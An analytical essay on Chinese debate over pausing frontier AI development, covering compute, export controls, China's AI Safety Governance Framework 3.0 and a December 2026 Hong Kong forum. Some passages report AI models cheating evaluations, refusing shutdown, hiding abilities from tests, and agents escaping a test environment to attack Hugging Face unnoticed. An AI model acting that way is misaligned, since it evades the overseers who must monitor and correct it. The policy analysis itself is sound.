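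But a year earlier Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had complained that many Chinese companies still relied on manpower and did not make full use even of ordinary office software. He was speaking on a panel in Beijing in March 2024, translated in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). Both descriptions may well be accurate, because a company can connect a chatbot to its website in an afternoon, and disconnect it about as quickly, without changing how the company works.

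In June 2026 Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan responded to Anthropic's report on AI that builds its successors in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They wrote that no pause could cover all the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source communities developing AI. They contrasted AI with nuclear technology, which needs expensive facilities and has stayed within a small number of states. Even if the prominent AI companies complied with a pause, they argued, others could continue in secret.

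They had two further reasons for thinking that a pause would fail. The first was that AI changes too quickly for arms control, which has dealt with weapons that change slowly. Developers now update frontier models within months or weeks, so the models could pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. The second was that major states treat rapid progress in AI as a matter of national security, and none is inclined to restrict itself.

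The speed of AI development is a good objection to a treaty that names particular models. It is a weaker objection to a treaty that limits the compute in a training run or requires a safety test at each new level of capability, because those rules would also cover models developed after it was signed. The argument about national interest is a prediction that governments will refuse to stop, and it doesn't show that they would be unable to stop if they agreed.

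### What a stop would cost

Those who say that stopping would mean giving up too much have mostly pointed to AI's benefits, without estimating the size of the benefits or the drawbacks. Zhou cited productivity and competitiveness. Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University, told the Boao Forum that people should embrace technological change instead of worrying about it. He granted that there might be fewer jobs, but expected people to have more opportunities to enjoy life. Shen predicted that generative AI would create new occupations, and that more than half of all people would eventually work as "instructors" who guide AI through its tasks. Some of the anonymous survey respondents simply wrote that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

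All of these are benefits of having AI, but a pause would only delay the added benefits of models that nobody has trained yet. A six-month pause would cost roughly what people lose by getting those models half a year later, plus any disruption to developers. This could still be a large sum, but it is much smaller than the value of an industrial revolution, which is the figure Zhou had in mind.

How much smaller depends partly on whether AI applications can keep advancing without progress at the frontier, which the panel in Beijing disagreed about. Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's parent company ByteDance, thought that small models built for one purpose could often match a large general model at lower cost. If so, Chinese companies could keep finding new uses for AI during a pause in frontier training. Zhang Hongjiang disagreed. He said that ChatGPT had made all kinds of translation software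 obsolete, and warned Chinese companies not to assume that they would catch up through applications as they had with the mobile internet. On his view, progress at the frontier determines which applications remain viable, and a pause would hold all of them back.

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) described a growing number of sceptics in Chinese media, universities and policy circles who think that people have oversold AI and that it may not bring the growth that many predict. They also complain of poorly coordinated projects. If they are right, China would lose little by delaying AI development. However, someone who thinks AI is overrated may also think that it is not dangerous, and would then see no reason to pause it.

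Weighing a pause also requires estimating the harm it might prevent. Zhou put this close to zero for China because he considered Chinese models too weak to be dangerous, while Zeng, who was thinking of extinction, put it very high. Their estimates were so far apart that even an exact figure for lost productivity would not have settled their disagreement.

### What the three inputs do in training

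On 9 June 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave the keynote speech at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. The American think tank CSIS published a translation of a newspaper report on the speech, *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Wu said that ChatGPT had brought forward the era of general AI and was leading a new industrial revolution. He expected people and machines to divide work in new ways, which would raise output and lower costs. He also said that whoever had advantages in computing power, algorithms and data might hope to command the capacity for future development.

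That sentence gives the reason for the third claim, although Wu did not say in it that China lagged in any of the three. The report of his speech does not mention a pause, so it does not support citing the speech as a reply to the letter. The speech does show how a senior science official talked about AI ten weeks after the letter. He expected AI to produce new forms of intelligence, including superintelligence, and described them as increasingly valuable and disruptive. He ended by saying he hoped for international cooperation. In November he led the Chinese delegation to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England.

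The data used to train a model are mainly text, which a computer splits into tokens (words or parts of words). During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The algorithms are the model's design and the procedure that slightly corrects its parameters after each wrong prediction. Compute is the arithmetic that these predictions and corrections require.

A common rule of thumb connects them:

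C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The factor of six comes from using about two operations per parameter to help predict each token and about four more to work out the parameter's correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a good chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would finish the run in about 17 days, and a university with a hundred would need nearly five years.

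By the same rule, one input can make up for a shortage of another. If a country can get only chips that are half as fast, it needs twice as many of them or twice as long. If its researchers find a design that uses only a tenth of the parameters for each token, the run needs about a tenth of the operations. Tsinghua AIR has called for algorithms of this kind, arguing that current large models activate nearly all their parts at once, whereas a human brain runs 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts. Better algorithms are therefore most valuable to a country short of chips, though a country with more chips can use them too.

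### Where China was thought weak in 2023 and 2024

Calls for China to build up algorithms, computing power and data date back to the time of the pause letter. On 29 March 2023, the day before the company refusals, executives and experts at Boao asked the government and companies to work together on an independent Chinese platform for large models, freer movement of data and more computing power, according to *China's tech firms, govt require more cooperation* (Cheng, 2023). They wanted China to gain a lead in global technological competition.

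Two weeks later Zhang Zhihua (2023), of Peking University's mathematics school, blamed universities for China's shortage of first-rate people in algorithms and engineering. He argued that competition for resources had separated computer science from statistics, although machine learning needs both. Theory and computer systems are difficult and slow to produce results, so researchers preferred topics that would yield papers quickly. He proposed teaching computer science and statistics together and training doctoral students on important problems, and he asked the state to build a large public platform of compute and data for people outside the big institutions. He wrote that a country as large as China must have people who really build general AI models.

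A February 2024 commentary in China Daily also found China weak in basic theory and original algorithms, and short of creative technical leaders. It partly blamed Chinese internet companies and venture capitalists, saying they were good at inventing business models but preferred to follow others rather than gamble on a technology with no foreseeable way to make money. It also warned that American restrictions on chips might widen the gap in computing power.

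Those restrictions began in October 2022, when the United States limited exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it extended the limits to the A800 and H800, slower chips that the American company Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, examines China's response. By March 2023 more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning computing centres for AI. The Peng Cheng Laboratory was working with the electronics company Huawei on a network to share computing power between such centres, including those with different kinds of chip. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, expected people to buy computing power as they buy electricity, without caring where it came from.

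China was short of computing power partly because it was divided among many developers. Chinese companies and laboratories had produced 79 large models by May 2023. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained that this "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing resources too thinly and delayed a model of national importance. He wanted the state to direct the work as it had once directed the nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. At the Beijing panel, Xue Lan doubted that China could still pool its computing resources in that way, and thought it would have been easier under the planned economy.

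Data was the least clear of the three weaknesses. Li Hang said there was much less good text in Chinese than in English, especially on the internet, but he expected machine translation to help and did not think the gap would be a major obstacle. The China Daily commentary counted data among the country's strengths because a large and highly digital economy produces a lot of it. The two assessments probably concern different kinds of data. Records from factories and shops are useful for industrial applications, but they are a poor substitute for books and articles for training a general language model.

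The panel also questioned whether algorithms, compute and data were the right priorities. Li called the shortage of compute a relatively short-term problem and thought that training people mattered most in the long run. Zhang Hongjiang pointed out that Chinese institutions took the top nine places in a ranking by number of AI papers, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tenth, and said that China now had to turn quantity into quality. Xue thought China most lacked an "ecosystem" in which companies and universities worked together. These views are partly compatible with the usual list, since original algorithms come from talented people, but they suggest that computing centres alone would not have closed the gap.

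Li was too optimistic about compute. In January 2025, ten months after the panel, the senior computer scientist Li Guojie still listed how to overcome the compute shortage among the questions of general concern in his field (Li 2025, *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology*).

### Where China stood in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the gap had narrowed. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan professor who studies American policy, discussed it in an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Her example was Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that had caused alarm in Washington. She thought it showed that Chinese developers could combine low cost, open weights and competence at complex tasks, and that years of export controls had failed to keep them from the frontier. She also noted that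 Moonshot admits in its technical report that Kimi K3 is weaker overall than the best closed American models. This is good evidence that a gap remained, since a developer has little reason to understate its own product.

Chinese developers achieved this while the controls grew tighter. In 2024 the American government added to the controls more chipmaking equipment and software tools, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI processor with data. According to Cai, the first Trump administration mostly decided which companies could buy American technology, while the Biden administration looked for the points in the supply chain that limit how capable a Chinese model can become. By August 2026 officials in Washington were reportedly considering restrictions on the Chinese models themselves, such as stopping American companies from hosting them.

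Some people in China argue that such pressure strengthens Chinese industry. Cai was more cautious, expecting further controls to raise costs at first and then push Chinese companies towards domestic substitutes. She thought a leap in capability might follow after a long time, but only if China also made progress in basic research, industrial use and foreign markets. If companies merely duplicated one another's work or settled for inferior substitutes, she thought the pressure could make the gap permanent.

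On funding, Cai cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put American private investment in AI in 2025 at about 23 times the Chinese figure. As she pointed out, this leaves out Chinese state funds and public spending on infrastructure, so the real ratio is lower. She said China still had to improve in three areas: core technology and the inputs to innovation, turning AI into industrial products, and attracting users and developers abroad. Only the first corresponds to the old list of algorithms, compute and data.

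China's position is strongest in open-weight models. Li Hang said in 2024 that the best company will never release its model openly, and the second-best will not either if it hopes to compete for first place, but the third or fourth may release one to gain some advantage. If he is right, Chinese developers release their weights partly because they are behind, and might stop if they took the lead. Cai thought Washington was most afraid that the contest would change from a race to catch up with closed American models to a competition over open ones that people all over the world use and improve.

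### Training can stop while people keep using AI

Finished models keep working without further training, so the wide use of AI does not mean that training cannot stop. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026 and Anthropic later delayed its next model, customers of both companies kept using the existing products.

A government can also act quickly. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's own researchers described how the American Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers. The models had been out for three days, so hardly anyone can have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had built into their work would have been far harder, but a pause in training would affect models at an even earlier stage,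 before they have any users. The Chinese state has the power to stop a company too, as it showed when it suspended Ant Group's share listing.

Wide use does make a pause harder, though indirectly. As companies and officials rely more on AI, more people expect to gain from the next model and will lobby for it. Income from existing models also pays for training their successors. Both effects make a government less likely to want a pause, but it could still impose one.

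The dispersal of AI developers is a better argument, but it applies more to ordinary AI development than to the frontier. Anthropic's proposal concerned well-resourced frontier laboratories, and most of the thousands of start-ups and university groups in the Fudan analysis are not that. Several of the Chinese experts who want more compute have explained why. Zhang Zhihua wrote that the compute and data needed for general AI shut out independent developers, who feel they lack the means. MERICS found that training could be prohibitively expensive for start-ups as advanced chips became scarcer, and that many of the later Chinese models were adaptations of LLaMA, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. If, as Zhang Yunquan complained, a hundred competing models left China without enough chips for a leading one, the large number of developers does not show that many of them can reach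 the frontier.

Frontier laboratories face a different difficulty. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described a growing agreement among American developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no laboratory can risk slowing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they stopped together. A Chinese-language column from the University of Hong Kong's business school had made the same comparison after the 2023 letter, and concluded that companies could hardly escape the dilemma unless governments intervened. Zhou's claim that AI was no longer subject to individual will is true of any one company head, but not of a few companies and two governments acting together, though it is unclear whether each could check on the others.

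Dispersal matters most for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people everywhere hold copies that nobody can recall. A pause in training new models from scratch would not stop them from adapting the model or combining it with other software. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, also helps weaker laboratories advance cheaply. But it helps them approach the strongest model much more than overtake it, so if the leaders stopped, their imitators would have no better model to learn from.

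If better algorithms cut the number of operations in a training run to a tenth, a laboratory with a thousand chips can train a model that once took ten thousand. The largest laboratories can use the same algorithms, and with ten times as many chips they will train a stronger model. The number of organisations at the frontier may therefore remain small, while more and more others become able to train models that were at the frontier two or three years earlier. A ban on training above a fixed level, such as that of GPT-4, would then get harder to enforce each year. The Fudan researchers' argument is a weak objection to a six-month pause at a few companies, but a serious one to a ban that has to last for decades.

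### What a country that is behind would gain

In 2023 some people in the United States, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that a pause would only benefit China. Fortune (2023) mentioned his view when Chinese regulators published their own draft limits on generative AI that April. In *Halting AI*, the Indian journalist Das (2023) accused the Chinese scientists who supported the letter calling for a pause of sharing an ulterior motive with Musk.

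Simple arithmetic supports these suspicions. If Chinese companies were two years behind and kept working while OpenAI paused for six months, they would have ended up about eighteen months behind. Yet the heads of those Chinese companies, who had the most to gain, rejected the letter. They may not have read it closely, or may have feared that any limit would soon apply to them as well. They also needed to persuade investors and officials that large models were worth the money, which would have been harder if they had agreed that the best ones were dangerous. Chinese developers were also building on American models and software tools, so they would have had less to borrow if American research had slowed.

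Zhou said that it was too early for China to worry because its models were two years behind, but that gap could also have been a reason to worry. If stronger models are more dangerous, the danger was then greatest in American laboratories, and restraint by Chinese companies would have done little to reduce it. People in China would also be affected if an American company lost control of a powerful system. A country that is behind therefore has little reason to pause on its own but strong reason to want the leading country to pause.

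By 2026 this reasoning applied less well to China. Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were close behind the best American ones, so a limit on the most advanced models would soon restrict Chinese laboratories too, and some of the danger would come from their own systems. China would also have less catching up to do during a pause.

China's potential gain from a limit on AI now depended more on the kind of limit. A ceiling on capability, like the one in the 2023 letter, makes the leader wait while the follower catches up. But if every laboratory must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, as Amodei proposes for American companies, all of them are delayed by about the same amount and the leader stays ahead. A temporary ceiling can also hurt the follower, because the richer country can keep buying chips during the pause and pull away when it ends. American companies would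 be better placed to do that because they have far more private money and freer access to advanced chips.

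## The official view: development under safety rules

Chinese officials share Zeng Yi's fear that people could lose control of AI, but like the company heads, they want to develop it quickly. They try to reconcile these concerns by regulating particular systems and uses while the field as a whole keeps advancing. On this view, an agent that can make payments needs safeguards proportionate to the harm it could do, but laboratories needn't stop training better models because of its dangers.

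### Development and security as a pair

Chinese policy documents routinely present development and security as aims that the country must pursue together. Xi Jinping did the same when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), lists four points he made. The first covered innovation, open source and the use of AI across industry. In the second, on risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

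In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but Beijing usually complains about American export controls in these terms. He evidently saw no conflict between this and his previous sentence, because he regards safety rules and trade restrictions as different things. A government that feared losing control of AI might see them as more closely linked, since advanced chips are one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders can count and withhold.

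Taken literally, "always under human control" would mean that developers should not release a model, or perhaps even run it, unless they could show that people would keep control of it. The summary does not cover what should happen if AI capabilities advanced faster than people's ability to control them, which is largely what the pause debate is about.

The conference's closing document came slightly closer to addressing the pace of AI development. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) includes the sentence "Global leading AI enterprises should advance R&D with prudence", which applies prudence to research and development, not just to product releases. But the statement is not binding and gives no way to measure prudence, and its first numbered point calls innovation the core driving force behind AI. "Global leading" may also have referred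 mainly to American companies, which were still ahead.

Officials and their advisers often present safety as necessary for growth. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance"), published in January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, compares AI development to a flywheel in which innovation leads to uses and uses lead to more innovation. It argues that the industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the wheel. This argument is persuasive for faults that drive customers away, but less so for a danger that doesn't hurt sales until very late.

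The formula is also a poor guide to how fast a speaker thinks AI should develop. At the same conference Zeng praised China's system for mobilising national resources because it "coordinates development and security", according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). Five months earlier he had said it would be better to slow down a bit.

### Who wrote the framework of September 2026, and what force it has

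The fullest statement of the official view is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026 at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. The national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, wrote it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and involved specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean analysis of the text, counts 26 participating organisations. Some of the companies that would have to follow the framework therefore helped to write it, which probably made it more practical but also made a demand to stop training unlikely.

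The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. In a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies, so a sensible company will check itself against it first (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He also expected companies that followed it voluntarily to win more trust from customers.

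Guidance of this kind can become more formal over time. According to OhmyNews, the committee's ideas pass into national standards, then into rules for each industry, and finally into the way companies grade their own risks. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford University discussion of Xi's speech, noticed that officials in Shanghai used careful language that companies would interpret and might benefit from aligning with. The government can thus influence companies without a statute. But a company has more freedom to interpret a hint than a prohibition, and it will be most tempted to interpret guidance in its own favor when complying would mean losing its lead.

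### The risks, including self-improvement

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, including its models, algorithms and data. Application risks come from its use. Derivative risks are AI's wider effects, for example on employment and ethics. The fifth of the framework's principles is to ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control.

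OhmyNews finds that the list includes the catastrophic dangers that American legislators discuss, but is much broader. It also covers content that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and the "information cocoons" in which users see only what suits them. The drafters even count supply disruptions from other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks. A chip shortage could interrupt a service that a hospital relies on, but it does not make a model harder to control, and including it treats a political complaint as a technical hazard.

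According to the preface, the committee thought a new version was necessary because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, cyberattacks had become more automated, and dangers in computer networks were spreading into the physical world. The drafters also discussed recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report, translates their conclusion that whether AI's speed and direction will exceed human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance". In Chinese, the drafters wrote that AI "has already shown" a self-accelerating trend, which is a little firmer than Bloomberg's translation that AI shows a tendency towards self-improvement.

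An official Chinese body described the same danger that Amodei had described the weekend before, and it explicitly mentioned speed. The bilingual document runs to about 130 pages, so it can hardly have been written in response to his essay. The body appears to have reached a similar diagnosis independently, or at least from the same events, which is better evidence of official concern than another general remark about safety.

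The opening sentence of the principles gives development and security equal weight, but it also makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first task" and preventing risk the "starting point and end point". An official could quote it in favour of speed or of caution. It gives no guidance on which should take priority when a safety measure would seriously delay development, though "first task" helps anyone arguing against the delay.

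### What the framework asks developers to do

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework has separate guidelines for people who develop models, build applications, operate them and use them. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), which carries a state television report, says companies should build safety into each step from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft the framework, described three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Testing should continue throughout, and its content should change as the technology does.

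The framework has five grades of risk, and safeguards should match the grade. Wen called this a "dynamic balance", in which officials demand stricter safeguards for risks they judge to be higher. He did not think this would hold back innovation, because in his view an innovation that causes great damage is not really useful.

The rules for agents show most clearly how the method works. According to OhmyNews, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, make it obtain a person's approval before any high-risk operation, and cancel its credentials when it goes out of service. For example, a company that uses an agent to buy office supplies could let it compare prices and fill a basket but require a manager to approve payment. If the agent chose the wrong supplier, the manager could refuse and use the log to identify which agent had made the mistake.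 OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, with hiring, delegated authority, approvals and a procedure for leaving.

This is a sensible way to govern agents inside a company, and a pause in training would not help an office with a careless agent. It is less clear how well the approach would work on a model that could deceive its manager or get around its permissions. According to OhmyNews, the framework discusses models that have cheated in evaluations and refused commands to shut down, so its drafters know of this problem.

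Checking also requires tests, some of which do not yet exist. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre of the internet regulator, told state television that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for how well models' safety barriers hold. His centre helped to draft the framework, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its shortcomings. Until those tests exist, a company could follow the procedure and still not know whether its model is safe.

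Wen's balance is also hard to apply to the most dangerous models. If requirements rise with risk, a sufficiently dangerous model may need safeguards that nobody has invented. The developer would then have to wait, which would be a pause for that model, or go ahead with the best safeguards available. If it went ahead, requirements would no longer rise with risk for these models. Neither Wen's interview nor the state television report covers this case.

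Some leniency is intentional. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out products under supervision, and officials tolerate some mistakes so that both sides can learn from them. The framework adds conditions for entering a sandbox in different sectors and for avoiding liability. This arrangement suits a delivery robot, whose mistakes are local and whose operator can take it off the street, but not experiments that might cause irreversible harm.

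### How it differs from the earlier versions

TC260 has revised the framework every September since it first appeared. Wen described this as governing in small, quick steps and summed up the sequence roughly as follows.

| Version | Main emphasis | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Risks in the technology and its use | First official classification |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Wider effects on jobs and ethics | Principles for trustworthy AI |
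| 3.0, September 2026 | Agents and robots that act in the world | Separate risk categories for both, and a management scheme for agents |

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second version of the framework already showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and read the framework as reflecting how technical experts and policy advisers understood the risks.

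State television said the third version widened attention from single technical steps to the whole process, from data to supply chain, but this was less new than it sounded. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, had already credited the second version with moving from a static list of risks to governance over a system's full life cycle, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a European account of Chinese standards, described detailed recommendations for each stage. The third version's clearer changes are its attention to agents and its practical detail, which includes real cases and the approval and shutdown procedures described above.

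The preface raises the possibility that AI may outpace human anticipation, in which case annual revision, though quick by the standards of treaties, may be too slow. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, reported at the July conference that AI was shortening the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and analysis from years to days and severely cutting the time people had for review. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) adds that the organisation had monitored 47 frontier models and saw some beginning to improve themselves. Concordia AI proposed building safety mechanisms into development so that the two advance together, and did not, in HK01's account, call for a slowdown.

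### The rules that bind companies, and the planned law

China also has binding rules for companies. Since March 2022 companies that recommend content by algorithm have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Since January 2023 providers of deepfake tools have had to label artificial images, voices and video that might mislead people. Interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They make providers responsible for what their services produce, and require them to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launching a service that could influence public opinion.

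These measures give officials real power over products, but as issued they did not apply to an organisation that developed a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model and use it internally to design the next one before the filing requirement applied. The dangers of recursive self-improvement would arise at that stage. The Chinese state has ample power to intervene in a laboratory, but these rules do not specify when it should. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes earlier Chinese regulation as concerned mainly with generative AI, model filings, content moderation and data.

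In May 2026 the internet regulator and two economic ministries issued a document on AI agents that sets minimum safety requirements and proposes graded supervision. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* explains that this too is a policy document, not a law. In the same month Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, which it still lacked in December, according to the Free Press Journal.

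Experts had circulated a draft of such a law in March 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, described the draft as informal and noted that it would have exempted some open-source models from many requirements, whereas the 2026 framework sets red lines for downloading and using open models. The eventual law's scope will matter more for a pause than the risks it lists. If it covers training and internal use, officials could require a laboratory to prove safety before going further. A law that covers only services to the public would leave the most contested stage of development largely to the companies.

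### The Hong Kong forum

On 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published their essays, several Chinese experts discussed the essays at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal and the Free Press Journal both draw on a report in the South China Morning Post, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

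Gao Wen's "Development is paramount" closely resembles the framework's "first task". He opposed restrictions that would hinder development "simply because of one concern or another", and thought regulators should work on making AI systems trustworthy. But he thought restrictions should apply to systems that could go beyond their original design limits or change their own goals, though not to progress in AI as a whole.

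Gong Ke thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not company heads or other powerful people with vested interests. He argued that AI is an engineering system that people build, not a natural force beyond their control. His model was civil aviation, where companies continue to innovate under strict safety requirements. He also called for compulsory reporting of incidents.

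That last remark supports Gong against fatalists such as Zhou Hongyi, but it also weakens some objections to a pause. If people build AI and can control it, they can also decide to build it more slowly. Building AI also does not guarantee control over it, because developers choose a model's structure, data and training procedure but learn much of what it can do only by testing it afterwards.

Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one of them will cross the limits the companies have set. This was the most awkward point for the official view. Everyone on the panel reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. They accepted much of Amodei and Altman's account of the problem but disagreed with them about how to respond.

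### What Gao's exception would cover

How far Gao is from the advocates of a slowdown depends on whether he meant only systems that have already exceeded their design or also those that could. The surviving accounts paraphrase him, but all of them, including SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian version from the news agency TASS, refer to both. If he meant both, a regulator could restrict a model because of what it was able to do, without waiting for an accident.

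The developer of a frontier model cannot list in advance everything it will be able to do, so the model has no complete design specification to exceed. Read broadly, Gao's exception for models that could go beyond their original design would apply to almost every new frontier model, including all the systems he wanted to leave alone. He presumably meant something narrower, such as models that can escape the permissions and barriers their developers impose. Even that reading covers some of the strongest models in existence. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped their test environment in July 2026 to attack Hugging Face.

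The second part of the exception, about systems that change their own goals, bears directly on recursive self-improvement. A model that helps to design its successor may choose the training data, write the tests or decide which answers to reward. It can influence the successor's goals without changing its own, so a regulator who reads the exception literally might not restrict it. But if Gao is concerned that goals may change without a person deciding on the change, it should not matter whether they change within one model or from one model to the next. Amodei's waiting period before a new model helps to build others is aimed at the same process.

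Gao's exception therefore covers much of what a pause on self-improving systems or superintelligence would cover. It does not extend to the limit proposed in the 2023 letter, which would have applied whether or not a model showed signs of escaping control. The difference matters to him because a limit based on capability level holds back harmless and useful models along with dangerous ones, while his exception requires some reason to suspect a particular model.

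The accounts do not record what kind of restriction he had in mind. Cutting an agent's internet access and stopping all work on its successor are both restrictions, but only the second resembles a pause. It is also unclear who would bear the burden of proof. If the regulator had to show that a system fell within the exception, developers could continue whenever the evidence was uncertain. If developers had to show that it did not, the exception would work much like the rule Andrew Yao signed in 2023.

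### Catching a model in time

Xue's warning makes the exception hard to apply. A regulator cannot test a model before it is trained, and by the time training ends, the model may already have acted inside the laboratory. Testing therefore has to happen during training, and even frequent tests leave gaps. If a laboratory tests a model every four weeks and the model gains a dangerous ability the day after a test, nobody will look for that ability for almost four weeks. A model that recognises the test might hide the ability for longer.

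The attack in July suggests that a model can cross a limit well before anyone notices. *When AI Runs Itself*, published by the National Law Review, reports that more than 1,200 agents took part in the escape from the test environment, none of them alerted a researcher, and OpenAI noticed nothing until one of the targets began to trace the attack. It concludes that most current governance assumes a person can observe, evaluate and intervene, and that this may not remain true. It recommends continuous monitoring and outside review, which the Chinese framework also favours, though neither would have helped much if the monitors had looked in the wrong place.

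A regulator who takes Xue seriously could set the limit well before the point where danger is likely. For example, it could require a review whenever a model becomes much better at AI research, or whenever a training run exceeds a set amount of compute. Such a rule is easier to apply in time because the trigger is visible, but it will also apply to many models that would never have done anything dangerous. Gao would probably call this a restriction based on one concern or another, and the harm he fears would be real.

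Xue's warning is therefore hard to reconcile with restricting only systems that have been shown to be dangerous. A slowdown would not fully solve the problem either. Amodei's waiting period would not in itself reveal where the boundary is, and evaluators could spend all of it running the wrong tests. But it would give people more time to find the boundary, and keep the model from helping to build its successor in the meantime. For anyone who thinks developers cannot foresee when a system will cross it, this is a substantial advantage over a rule that takes effect only afterwards.

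### Certification before flight

Gong's comparison with aviation shows that strict safety rules need not end innovation. Regulators have made airliners very safe without limiting how fast engineers may improve them, and manufacturers have kept producing better aircraft. Compulsory reporting has helped, because a fault that one airline finds can lead to repairs at all the others.

But an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. The manufacturer has to show the authorities that the design meets their requirements, however strong demand for the aircraft is. Competition affects how quickly companies bring forward new designs, but the regulator decides when each is fit to fly. If AI were regulated the same way, a frontier developer that could not meet the standard would have to wait. The comparison therefore supports Gong's appeal to evidence but not his appeal to the market,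 at least for the decision that most concerns supporters of a pause.

China's filing requirement for AI models is the closest thing it has to a safety certificate, but it falls well short of one. The law firm Han Kun points out in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）* that using a filed model does not prove a finished product compliant. A hospital robot, for example, may use a different version of the model from the one filed, or use it for a different function or in conditions that differ from those tested.

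Approving an aircraft before it carries passengers is early enough, because it cannot crash into anyone while it is on the assembly line. An AI model can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in an evaluation before any customer had used them for that purpose. An equivalent safeguard for AI would have to start before a laboratory gives a powerful model tools and network access, and perhaps during training. This is earlier than the Chinese rules on public services apply, and close to what Amodei proposes.

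Aviation regulators also know more about what they are certifying. Engineers can calculate the greatest load a wing should meet in service, and the rules usually require the wing to withstand one and a half times that load. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable margin for a model's tendency to deceive or disobey. Aircraft accidents also usually involve one aircraft at a time. Jeff Wu, an engineer at Anthropic, said at the July conference that one software update to many cars could cause failures everywhere within a very short time, whereas human drivers do not all steer into pedestrians at once.

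Regulators can ground an aircraft when they find a serious fault. In March 2019 China's aviation authority was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, after two crashes in less than five months, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Manufacturers meanwhile continued to develop other aircraft. Stopping one AI model until its maker has corrected it would fit both Gong's comparison and Gao's exception, and Amodei wants American authorities to have this kind of power. A halt to all frontier training would be more like grounding every new type of aircraft, which aviation authorities do not do when one type has a fault.

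## The charge that slowdown calls protect American firms

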